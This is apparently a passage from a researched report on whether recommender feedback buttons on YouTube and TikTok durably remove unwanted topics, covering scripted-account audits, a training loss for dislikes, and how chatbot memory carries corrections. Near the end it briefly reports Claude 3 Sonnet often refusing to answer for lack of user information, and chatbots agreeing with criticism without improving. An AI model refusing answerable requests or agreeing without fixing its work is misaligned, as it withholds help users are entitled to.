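The Michigan experiment is a cleaner test because it used YouTube's own button. Afterwards, only about one in 200 homepage recommendations came from a channel that YouTube had been told not to recommend. YouTube's claim about channels was therefore nearly true, but its controls did little about topics unless users pressed them repeatedly.

### Scripted accounts that try to lose a topic

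In a sock puppet audit, researchers write a script that logs in to a platform, behaves like a user and records what the platform recommends. They can give two accounts the same history, press a button on only one, and attribute later differences to the button with more confidence than they could with real people. They can also decide in advance which topic is unwanted. But a script has no preferences, so the audit can't show whether a real user would think the feed had improved. Kaplan and colleagues, who used the method on TikTok, point out that a change large enough for an audit to detect may still fall short of what users expect.

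Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 such accounts in August 2022, and 139 completed the test. They assigned each account one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the US political left or the US political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, then spent 40 rounds trying to remove the topic.

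Five accounts per topic used each strategy. Some pressed "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Dislike" on a recommended video. Others disliked videos they had already watched, deleted them from their history, or watched neutral news instead. A control group only refreshed the homepage. An account assigned to "Not interested" pressed the button on the first recommended video that came from a listed channel on its topic. If it found none, it refreshed the page, so an account pressed the button fewer than 40 times if it quickly cleared those channels from its homepage.

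YouTube's recommendations vary with time and place, and this variation could be mistaken for an effect of the buttons. Liu and colleagues therefore ran all the accounts for a topic in parallel from one region, each with its own internet address. They also drew up five lists of videos per topic and gave each list to one account in every strategy. They recorded the top ten recommendations on each account's homepage, and the top ten beside a particular video on the topic, before and after the account watched videos and again after the attempt to remove the topic.

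Watching the videos changed the homepage considerably. Political-left channels, for instance, rose from 6% of recommendations to 28%. No topic took up more than half of the page.

"Not interested" then removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. It cut the share of recommendations about the alt-right from 18% to zero, antitheism from 42% to 2% and the political right from 26% to 2%, but the political left only from 28% to 10%. Deleting watched videos removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. In the control group, which only refreshed the page, the topic's share grew by 32% on average, so the before-and-after figures probably understate the buttons' effect.

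### Rejected channels and new ones

A topic can remain on the homepage because YouTube keeps recommending the channels a user rejected, or because it recommends other channels on the same topic. Liu and colleagues counted these two cases separately.

After repeated use of "Don't recommend channel", rejected channels made up between 0% and 2% of the homepage, depending on the topic, and new channels on the same topic made up between 16% and 24%. After repeated use of "Not interested", rejected channels had disappeared and new ones made up at most 10%. The "Not interested" feedback had therefore carried over to channels the account had never rejected, while "Don't recommend channel" had much less effect beyond the rejected channels.

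Blocking channels one at a time is especially slow when YouTube has many others to recommend. Before the political-left accounts began rejecting anything, 26% of their homepage recommendations came from political-left channels they had never watched and 2% from political-left channels they had watched. For the alt-right accounts, 5% came from unwatched alt-right channels and 16% from watched ones.

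Small differences in these results don't mean much. Each figure for one strategy and topic is based on 50 recommendations, ten from each of five accounts, so a single video changes it by two percentage points. The paper's overall homepage figures also differ by up to six points from the totals in its breakdown by channel.

### From the homepage to the page beside a video

None of the strategies significantly reduced recommendations of the topic beside a playing video. Among the political-left accounts that pressed "Not interested", the topic's share of recommendations fell from 28% to 10% on the homepage but stayed at 44% beside a playing video.

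These figures are enough to calculate a transfer ratio, the effect in the new context divided by the effect where the user gave the feedback. Without the control group, the calculation is simple:

**(44 − 44) ÷ (10 − 28) = 0 ÷ −18 = 0**

The control accounts' homepage share rose by 14 points, from 20% to 34%, and their video-page share fell by 4 points, from 38% to 34%. Subtracting these changes gives an effect of −18 − 14 = −32 points on the homepage and 0 − (−4) = +4 points on the video page. The ratio is then 4 ÷ −32, or about −0.13. Taken literally, this would mean the rejections slightly increased the topic's share of the video page, but 4 points is only two videos out of 50.

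Averaging the four topics gives a steadier estimate, with an effect of −33 points on the homepage and +1.5 on the video page, a ratio of about −0.05. The correction worked very well on the homepage, where the accounts gave it, but hardly carried over to the video page. A test of this size could still miss a change of a few points.

Liu and colleagues think that the video being played influences the recommendations beside it more than anything the user did earlier. Results from their political-left accounts support this. Political-left videos made up 41% of the recommendations on the video page before the accounts had watched any of their 40 videos, and 42% afterwards. In an earlier audit that Liu and colleagues discuss, the video page showed fewer conspiracy videos after accounts watched videos debunking the conspiracy theory. But the audit took its first measurement beside a video promoting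 the theory and its second beside a debunking video, so the change of video may explain the improvement.

Whether this page should respond to rejections at all depends on what people want from it. A user who opens a video about the political left may reasonably expect more of the same beside it, even if they rejected the topic on the homepage last week. If YouTube removed the topic there too, the page would be less useful to someone who had changed their mind or was researching the subject. But a person may also follow a friend's link to one video without wanting more recommendations on a topic they have spent an hour trying to avoid.

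There is also some evidence that the video page responds to viewing but not to rejection. For the political right, watching the 40 videos raised the topic's share of the page from 12% to 28%. Among the accounts that then used "Not interested", the share went from 32% to 30%. If what users watch affects the page, it is hard to justify disregarding what they reject by arguing that only the current video should matter there.

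The intended scope should depend on the control. Blocking a channel should remove it from every page, because the user named that channel. Rejecting a topic should make it rarer on the homepage and beside unrelated videos, but it need not disappear beside a video on that topic. Liu and colleagues didn't take measurements beside unrelated videos, so their audit doesn't show whether the rejections would have carried over there.

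### Why the two experiments rank the buttons differently

The experiments measured different things, so the columns below are comparable only as rankings.

| Control | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |
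| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two audits found similar results for "Don't recommend channel", but their results for "Not interested" differ by a factor of eight. Repetition probably explains much of this gap. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos over several months, on whatever subjects annoyed them. A scripted account could press "Not interested" up to 40 times within a few hours, always on the same topic. It is easier to infer a dislike of political videos from 40 presses than from one, whereas repeated use of "Don't recommend channel" mainly adds to the list of blocked channels. Researchers could test this explanation by running accounts that press each button one, five, ten or 40 times.

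Repeated deletion also erased nearly all of YouTube's record of what the scripted accounts had viewed, because they had watched 40 videos and deleted one in each of 40 rounds. A volunteer who deleted one video may have left years of similar viewing in their watch history.

Real people also keep using YouTube after they reject something. A volunteer might reject one video about the war in Ukraine and watch three others the same evening, while the scripted accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched nothing more on their topic. Liu and colleagues add that Mozilla's volunteers could still press YouTube's own buttons. If the control group did, their recommendations would have improved too, making Mozilla's button look less effective than it was.

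The two studies also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled one particular rejected video, while Liu and colleagues looked for anything from channels on a broad topic. Blocking a channel may do better on Mozilla's measure because videos from the same channel are often alike. That is only part of the explanation, since "Don't recommend channel" still came first when Mozilla left out pairs from the same channel. Mozilla's overall figures also include the sidebar, where feedback had less effect, while the 88% is for the homepage alone.

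Mozilla's extension sometimes sent a "Dislike" in place of "Not interested", but this does not explain why "Not interested" prevented only 11% of similar recommendations. Dislikes prevented 12% on their own, so if half the presses in the "Not interested" group had really been dislikes, the genuine ones would have prevented about 10%. If half the presses in the "Don't recommend channel" group had been dislikes, the genuine ones would have prevented 74%, compared with the 43% measured for the group, so the substitution may have hidden some of that button's effect.

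Mozilla's figures better reflect what a typical user got from using the controls occasionally in 2022. The Michigan figures show what a determined user could achieve on the homepage within a day, at least for four political topics and accounts in one part of the United States. Neither experiment supports telling users that pressing "Not interested" once removes 88% of a topic.

### Who knows the buttons exist

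Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of American users. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but only 56% knew of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". Of those who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them. Only 38% had used "Dislike" that way.

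People who had used the buttons rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" scored 4.1, deleting from the history 3.8, "Not interested" 3.4 and "Dislike" 2.5. This ranking is closer to Mozilla's than to the scripted test's, perhaps because the respondents, like Mozilla's volunteers, had pressed the buttons occasionally and kept watching. It's also easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become rarer.

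Even people who know about the buttons seldom use them. In data on about 7,600 users of a video service, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% had reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Effort is part of the problem, since YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation. Mozilla's volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched when they had the one-click button, compared with 37 in a separate group without it. A few very active people made that difference too uncertain to be statistically significant. Among volunteers who gave at most 50 pieces of feedback in total, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference.

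### How a platform trains on rejections

Outside auditors can see only which videos YouTube recommends. The study by Wang and colleagues at Google measured how a dislike changes the next recommendations, and it also explained how a recommender can learn from a dislike.

Their model condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, *s*, and describes each video with another list, *v*. It multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results to get a score, *s·v*. It then converts the scores into probabilities, so that a video's probability of being recommended is

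***p* = exp(*s·v*) ÷ the sum of exp(*s·v′*) over all videos *v′***

Training normally adjusts the model to make *p* high for videos that users enjoyed, by minimising −log *p*. Wang and colleagues added a second term for videos that users rejected:

**loss = −Σ *r* log *p*(enjoyed video) − Σ *w* log(1 − *p*(rejected video))**

Here *r* and *w* are weights that set how much each piece of feedback counts. The second term is large when the model gives a rejected video a high probability, and near zero when that probability is near zero.

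Minimising −log(1 − *p*) for a rejected video keeps the training stable. When *p* is small, the slope of this loss, 1/(1 − *p*), stays close to 1, so pushing down a video the user was never going to see reduces the loss very little. It would be simpler to treat a rejection as a negative like and minimise log *p*, but log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the training could keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely video even less likely. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, which is a million when *p* is one in a million, and such probabilities are common when the stock of videos is huge.

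An invented example shows how a rejection spreads to other videos. Suppose the model uses only two numbers, for exercise and for heavy metal, and describes a user as (2, 2). A clip of push-ups to heavy metal is (1, 1) and scores 4. A yoga video, (1, 0), and a concert, (0, 1), score 2 each. If the user rejects the push-up clip and the model learns to describe such a user as (1, 1), the clip's score falls to 2, but the yoga and concert scores also fall, to 1 each. The rejection doesn't show whether the user disliked the exercise or the music, so the model lowers both numbers. If the user then watches concerts, the model can raise the heavy metal number again. Real models use many more numbers, which rarely correspond to anything as clear as exercise or music.

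In Google's live test, the new training reduced repeated dislikes more than dislikes in general. Users disliked another item from the same creator 9.6% less often on the homepage and 7.1% less often in the full-screen feed, where the overall dislike rate fell by only 1.1%. Simply leaving disliked items out of the model's record of the user's history reduced homepage dislikes by 0.84%, about a third of the full method's reduction.

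Wang and colleagues also trained the model on skipped videos. In the full-screen feed, repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%, and a measure of users' overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%.

The 61% drop in similar content after one simulated dislike was measured at the very next step in a single component of the system, whereas Mozilla's 12% came from testing the complete product over months. A company that reports only immediate effects in one component will make its buttons look more effective than users find them.

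Better training doesn't show why somebody rejected a video. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user interested in food and animals who was shown a video of people barbecuing rabbits and found it cruel. Recommending less food would have been the wrong response. The researchers collected about 1,000 explanations that Tencent News users had given for disliking a video, sorted them into categories such as disturbing images and dull content, and used them to train a system that predicts whether a user will dislike a video and why. In a live test, the system reduced the rate of quick skips by 9.4%. This suggests that the predictions were useful, but people may skip less for many reasons, and the figure doesn't show how often the system identified the right reason for a dislike.

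### Newer audits and controls

No later audit appears to have repeated either of the 2022 experiments on YouTube's buttons. Two audits from 2026 use scripted accounts to study other questions. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines which languages YouTube promotes to children and adults in Kyrgyzstan. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether reading news on other websites affects recommendations. It used 100 accounts and found that recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims when the browser allowed tracking, but not when the browser blocked it. If that result holds, someone who rejects a topic on YouTube could bring it back by reading about it elsewhere, and auditors would need to control for browsing outside the site.

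The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of large platforms, but these don't necessarily measure how well a control works. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of the audit reports, YouTube's auditors at EY compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options and concluded that the options "influence the main parameters of the recommender system". Every button in Mozilla's experiment had some influence, even the one that prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. The review criticises such audits for overlooking whether users understand the controls and notice a difference.

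YouTube's controls have moved towards letting people describe what they want. Keverenge (2026) reports in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* that YouTube announced Custom Feeds in September 2026, which users create by typing a request. YouTube had begun testing the idea the year before. EconoTimes' *YouTube Adds Custom Feeds as It Updates Mobile Home Navigation* (2026) explains that a request can name a subject, an interest or particular channels. By November, Carson (2026) was recommending the feature in *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* as a way to manage the homepage.

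A typed request for a YouTube Custom Feed can make its scope much clearer than a press of "Not interested", but it applies only to a separate feed. A user who asks for calm exercise videos may get a suitable feed and still find push-ups to heavy metal on the ordinary homepage. An auditor could test this by giving two sets of scripted accounts the same viewing history, creating a Custom Feed for only one set, and comparing their ordinary homepages and the recommendations beside an unrelated video. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the feature is available only in English to signed-in viewers in the United States, and that a request expires after 30 days without use.

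## Testing whether a correction lasts: the TikTok experiments

A correction that works today can fail next month, so time is a context too. Testing across time is harder than testing across pages or channels. A tester can compare YouTube's homepage with a video page within a minute, but over a month the user watches more videos, creators post new ones and the company updates its software.

Suppose someone rejects cooking videos on TikTok, sees hardly any for a week, and finds plenty in their feed a month later. TikTok may have given the rejection less weight as it aged, or the user may have watched a few recipes to the end, which TikTok treated as renewed interest. Counting cooking videos before and after the rejection gives the same result in both cases. We can't rely on users' impressions either. Mozilla's volunteers thought their corrections on YouTube wore off, but Mozilla found no significant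 change in the effect over time in its data.

Topics can also disappear without any correction. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 scripted accounts for up to 16 days. Some began by watching videos on one contested topic. For about an hour a day, they then watched and liked anything that matched their topic and opinion, along with any cooking videos that came up. The accounts that started with climate change received only six climate videos in total, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. For the accounts that started with US politics, politics stayed at roughly 60–80% of videos. None of these accounts had rejected anything. If the climate accounts had pressed "Not Interested" on the first day, anyone counting climate videos before and after would have credited the button with a change that was going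 to happen anyway.

### Giving several accounts the same history

In an audit published in May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University gave several accounts on TikTok's mobile app the same history. The app regularly reports to TikTok's servers which videos an account has watched or skipped. The researchers recorded these reports from one account, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if it had watched the same videos. This method, which the researchers call cloning, let them make several copies of one account, have each respond differently to a topic, and compare the results.

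The researchers checked the method with an account that had watched cooking videos, four clones of it, and three new accounts with no history. They fetched 200 videos for each account using a request within the app that returns the next videos without reporting whether anyone watched them. Scrolling would have changed the feeds, because TikTok treats even a skip as feedback. The clones' feeds contained far more cooking than those of the new accounts, and the share of cooking didn't differ detectably among the clones or between them and the original. The individual videos still differed, since TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

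Using the mobile app also avoided a problem with TikTok's website, where an audit of explicit feedback may be testing signals that the recommender never uses. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran scripted accounts on the website and then asked TikTok for the data it held on them. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing.

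### Three phases of 200 videos

Kaplan and colleagues did five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). Each run had three phases of 200 videos on the For You feed, TikTok's main page.

In the first phase, an account built up an interest in a topic by searching for it and watching 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching videos on the topic to the end and skipping all others within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For an account that skipped every video, the feed was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% sports betting.

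In the second phase, the researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".

In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before. The other stopped objecting and watched the topic videos.

Before the fifteen full runs, the researchers used six clones of a cooking account to test whether negative feedback worked. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button, which was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history.

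This is a strong result for the button, especially since those accounts had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which gave TikTok a sign of interest along with each rejection. The effect might be larger for someone who rejects a video immediately, but the experiment didn't test this.

In ten of the fifteen full runs, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The difference was not significant in the other five. A user who never finds the button, which TikTok puts behind a long press or in the "Share" menu, can therefore still reduce a topic by skipping it, though usually by less.

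### What counted as a relapse

Kaplan and colleagues say that a topic "relapsed" when the account that stopped objecting to it received significantly more videos on it, at 99% confidence, than the matching account that kept objecting.

| Topic | Runs where the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
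| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In total, the topic relapsed in eleven of fifteen runs after skipping and in five of fifteen after "Not Interested".

An account could count as relapsed without returning to its old feed. If the account that kept objecting received four topic videos out of 200, the other account would count as relapsed at about 15, or 7.5% of its feed. That is less than the share of cooking videos that TikTok showed an account with no history. But a rise from 10 videos to 20 would not have counted, because the difference could too easily be chance. The counts therefore show how often the researchers detected a relapse, but not how large it was.

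More importantly, once the accounts stopped giving negative feedback, they still gave TikTok new signs of interest in the topic. Those that had been skipping videos on the topic began to watch them, and those that had been pressing the button kept watching but no longer pressed it after each video.

Press reports didn't make this clear. Northeastern Global News reported that the content returned within minutes, but mentioned only later in the article that the accounts had watched the videos. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), the signals work "only temporarily" and the algorithm gradually relapses unless users keep repeating them. A reader could reasonably conclude that a rejection expires by itself.

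The experiment had no accounts that pressed "Not Interested" for a while and then merely skipped the topic, which is probably what many users do, and none that stopped using the app for a week and then came back. The results show that a correction can fail when someone starts watching the topic again without objecting. It failed in a third of the runs that used the button.

### How much weight the counts can bear

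The differences between topics are uncertain because each topic had only five runs. Even the overall difference between skipping and the button isn't conclusive. If we treat the runs as independent, a gap at least as large as eleven versus five would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

"Not Interested" may also have prevented some relapses by reducing the number of videos TikTok offered on the rejected topic, since an account can only show renewed interest in videos it is offered. In the first cooking test, a feed with 16% cooking offered about 32 cooking videos in 200, while a feed with 4.75% offered about ten. Fewer relapses after "Not Interested" therefore don't prove that a rejection affects TikTok's recommendations for longer than a skip does.

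Cooking may also have come back so often partly because it is common on TikTok even without personalisation. But how common a topic is can't be the whole explanation, because fitness and sports betting were equally rare in the feed of an account with no history, yet fitness relapsed after skipping in four runs and sports betting in only two. TikTok's rules limiting when it shows gambling content may have kept some sports betting videos out of the feed. With so few runs, the difference may also be due to chance.

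Chance differences between feeds can grow over time. If an account happens to receive three recipes early on and watches them all, TikTok may show it more, while an identical account that received none may continue to see none. The researchers' significance test doesn't capture this because it treats the 200 videos as independent draws. Repeating each comparison with many pairs of clones would show how much the feeds of two accounts can differ even when the accounts behave identically.

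Cloning also can't guarantee that TikTok uses the same version of its software for every account. TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users to measure engagement, according to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). A test like this could give two clones different versions. The clones matched closely in the validation, which suggests that this wasn't a large problem, but the validation used only one original account.

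An AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and other text, without watching them. When four of the researchers labelled 300 videos for each topic, its labels matched their majority view at least 94% of the time. But it missed 21% of the cooking videos, so the feeds probably contained more cooking than reported. The accounts also skipped the videos it missed instead of watching or rejecting them. These errors should have affected all the clones similarly, so they distort the percentages more than the comparisons between accounts.

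The scripts behaved more narrowly than people do. They followed one topic, never liked or shared anything, and gave negative feedback on every video they recognised as being on that topic. They also didn't switch to a new topic. In Pecher and colleagues' experiment, cooking videos displaced several other topics once the accounts began watching them, so a correction may last longer for a person who rejects sports betting videos and starts watching gardening videos.

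### Three reasons a topic might return

A rejected topic could come back for at least three reasons, and each would call for a different remedy:

- **Forgetting:** TikTok gives a rejection less weight as it gets older, whatever the user does in the meantime.
- **Fresh evidence:** TikTok still counts the rejection, but newer views outweigh it.
- **Ranking:** TikTok is designed to trust what people watch over what they say they want, even when both signals are equally recent.

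An invented scoring rule shows how the three explanations differ. Under the fresh-evidence explanation, each view of a cooking video might add 1 point to a user's cooking score and each rejection subtract 3. Ten rejections would lower the score by 30, but if the user then watched 40 cooking videos, it would end up 10 points higher than before the rejections, even though the rejections still counted in full. Under the forgetting explanation, each rejection might lose half its weight every week, so after four weeks the ten rejections would subtract only about 2 points. Under the ranking explanation, a view might add 3 points and a rejection subtract only 1, so the user would have to reject three videos to cancel a single view.

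The first cooking test is evidence against a simple version of the ranking explanation. The two accounts that pressed "Not Interested" received 19 cooking videos in total, so each can have pressed the button only about ten times. Their shared history included dozens of cooking videos watched to the end, and they watched each new one before rejecting it. Cooking videos still became about as rare as on an account with no history. Either TikTok gives a rejection much more weight than a view, or it gives recent signals much more weight than old ones.

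The relapses could have happened even if TikTok still had the rejections on record, because it can learn an interest from scratch within 200 videos. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran scripted accounts that rewatched and liked every video on their topic and followed its creator. TikTok began to recommend the topic much more often after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, and the increase lasted. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts sent weaker signals because they only watched, but their third phase was probably long enough for TikTok to learn the interest again.

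Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video shaped the feed more than following or liking did, whereas earlier audits had found following to be the strongest signal. In the feeds of accounts that liked videos on chosen topics, the share of those topics fell at first and rose strongly only after about 1,000 videos. If other explicit signals also take that long, a phase of 200 videos is too short to show their full effect. But Mosnar and colleagues made their comparison on the website, where TikTok may have ignored the likes, so it doesn't show that the company favours viewing over users' stated wishes.

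Fresh evidence seems the most likely explanation for the relapses Kaplan and colleagues observed. It fits both how quickly the button worked and how quickly some topics returned. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate the three explanations, and more than one could be true.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The researchers could run a better test with their own tools. They would start with many clones of an account with an interest in cooking and have half of the clones reject ten cooking videos.

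To test for forgetting, the researchers would leave some clones from each half unused for a day, a week or a month, then fetch the next 200 videos without reporting any viewing. If the difference between the two halves shrank the longer the clones went unused, the rejections would be losing their effect with time alone. The clones that rejected nothing are needed for comparison because TikTok may also give less weight to an old interest in cooking.

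To test the effect of fresh evidence, other clones would watch one, five or 20 cooking videos immediately after the rejections. New accounts that had never watched or rejected cooking videos would watch the same ones. If the clones needed more views than the new accounts before cooking videos became common in their feeds, the rejections would still be affecting TikTok's recommendations. If they needed fewer, the old interest would still be affecting them despite the correction. The researchers could show both groups exactly the same videos because their method can report a view of any video they choose, without waiting for TikTok to recommend it.

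Finding out whether TikTok gives more weight to watching or rejecting videos requires testing both orders. Some cloned accounts would reject ten videos and then watch ten, and others would do the reverse. If the later signal had more effect in both cases, TikTok would be favouring the most recent signal. If watching had more effect in both, TikTok would be giving behaviour more weight than stated wishes.

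The study could also include accounts that press "Not Interested" several times and skip the topic from then on. This would most closely match the situation the press reports describe.

### When a stated wish conflicts with later viewing

Even if new evidence fully explains the relapses, it isn't obvious that TikTok should let that evidence override a rejection. Someone who got bored with cooking and later starts watching recipes again probably wants them back. TikTok gets the same signal when someone who is trying to stop gambling watches one betting video late at night, but that person probably doesn't want more.

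Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. He argues that a deliberate instruction should have a defined effect rather than being one more signal that later behaviour can outweigh. He distinguishes between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A request to show less can reasonably adapt to what the user does next, but he thinks a pause should not end early because the user reads one related article.

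The intended scope of a correction should therefore include how long it lasts and what, if anything, ends it. TikTok's descriptions of its button leave unclear even what the correction applies to. In its 2019 guide, TikTok promised less of "that sort of video", while Grover and Wang, two product heads at the company, write that "not interested" lets people skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound. By the second description, TikTok never promised to suppress a topic, and the button did more in the cooking test than the company had said it would.

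TikTok also lets users refresh their feed, which Grover and Wang say makes it look like a new user's. New interactions then shape it again. The feeds in Baumann and colleagues' experiment adapted quickly to an interest, so a refresh may not keep a topic away for long if the user still watches it.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on children's accounts advise platforms to give priority to what minors say they want over signals such as viewing time. They also call for feedback to have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations, and list "I am not interested in" as one kind that should count. The guidelines are voluntary, but Trattner notes that the Commission draws on them when it assesses compliance with the Digital Services Act. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labelled violates that law.

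The five relapses after "Not Interested" are failures if the button is supposed to keep a topic away until the user says otherwise, even though the accounts had started watching without objecting. If the button is only supposed to reduce a topic for now, the topic's return may be acceptable once the user has watched several more videos on it.

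## Carrying one person's corrections into later chatbot conversations

A user correcting a chatbot can specify when the correction applies, as in "don't use emojis in emails to my boss again", which they can't do by pressing "Not Interested" on TikTok. But in a later chat, the model can follow the correction only if the software adds some version of it to the text the model reads.

Within the same chat, the complaint is already part of the conversation, and chatbots readily accept it. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of chatbots that reproduce perpetrators' language, researchers criticised every answer in which a model had not refused the request. Every model acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism each time, including ChatGPT 5.2 in all 142 cases.

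An assistant that agrees with a correction may still fail to give a better answer. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had assistants try again where an earlier answer had failed a user, and an AI judge standing in for the user rated only 43% of the new answers satisfactory. Assistants repaired 55% of factual errors, but only 33% of answers with the wrong length or amount of detail and 32% of those with bad formatting. Length, detail and formatting faults made up over a third of the benchmark, and they are the sort of thing people ask a chatbot to stop doing.

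*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* also repeated its original prompts in fresh sessions, on the same day and a week later. It assumed that the earlier criticism couldn't affect these sessions, because nothing connected them to the first. Memory features and standing instructions are meant to supply that connection.

### Where a correction can get lost

A user's complaint about emojis can affect next month's emails only if the software detects the complaint, summarises it, stores the summary and retrieves it for the right request, and the model then follows it.

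ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember", according to OpenAI. A complaint such as "emojis again?" would probably not have been saved. The background process that OpenAI added in 2025 can also pick up things a user mentions in passing.

Summarising a correction can change its meaning. "No emojis in emails to my boss" might become "dislikes emojis", which is too broad, or "prefers formal emails", which is a different request. Some corrections are never saved. By default, Claude saves nothing about health, religion or politics, so a user who says "stop suggesting fasting, I'm diabetic" may have to repeat it in the next chat unless they have turned on memory for sensitive topics.

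Retrieval is harder when the later request looks different from the complaint. If the user writes "tell Maria I'll be late on Friday", the software has to identify Maria as the boss. Even if the software retrieves the right note, the model may add a smiling face.

ChatGPT now gives users a clue about which step failed. OpenAI says "Sources" may appear below a personalised answer, listing the past chats, saved memories or instructions that contributed to it. If the note about emojis is listed, the model probably received it but didn't follow it. If it's missing, an earlier step probably failed, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

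### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

ChatGPT users write their own custom instructions, and the software applies them to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that a change takes effect immediately, even in existing conversations. Free users get 1,500 characters and most paying users get 5,000. The user has to state any limits on when an instruction applies, and the model has to follow them. In experiments by Stephan and colleagues, models applied a correction in the prompt to unrelated requests, which suggests that a model will sometimes fail to follow such limits.

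ChatGPT's memory is more selective, since ChatGPT picks out what is relevant to each answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. The newer version of memory keeps a broad summary instead of separate notes. Users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. The summary they see may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses.

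Claude saves memories as separate topics during chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a correction to one topic applies to every later conversation, and memory also carries over to cloud tasks in Cowork. A complaint about a chat answer can therefore affect a report that Claude writes as an agent. A chat in one project can't draw on another project's memory, but what Claude learns in a project can reach ordinary chats unless the user separates the two.

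Gemini users can add preferences in the settings or ask it to remember something during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Its Personal Intelligence feature can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos, searches and YouTube history. In March 2026, Google was gradually releasing this feature to paying adult subscribers in the United States who used Gemini in English.

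Activity in other apps gives an assistant far more to learn from, but much of it is ambiguous. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, draws on over a million real social media interactions by 200 people. Nearly 64% of those interactions are skips, which don't always mean dislike.

### Finding a preference and using it

Most published tests examine the later steps, retrieving a preference and obeying it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a preference and a later question. The researchers wrote each question so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation between the preference and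 the question. An AI judge then checked whether the answer respected the preference. The researchers reviewed 200 of its judgements by hand and found about 5% wrong.

With only five turns of other conversation, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30%. The researchers then tried adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences. They also gave three more advanced models questions about restaurants while travelling:

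| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini could evidently find the preference but didn't use it without a reminder. After 300, the reminder no longer helped, probably because Gemini could no longer find the preference. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but comparing results with and without the reminder is still a good way to tell whether a model is failing to find a preference or failing to use it. Zhao and colleagues also tried searching the conversation for the five exchanges most similar to the question and adding them to the prompt. This worked best for most of the six models on which they compared the methods.

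Reminders sometimes caused models to invent preferences, and often caused Claude 3 Sonnet to refuse to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Models followed a preference more reliably when the user had also stated others, even one that contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra preferences increased the model's attention to all of them.

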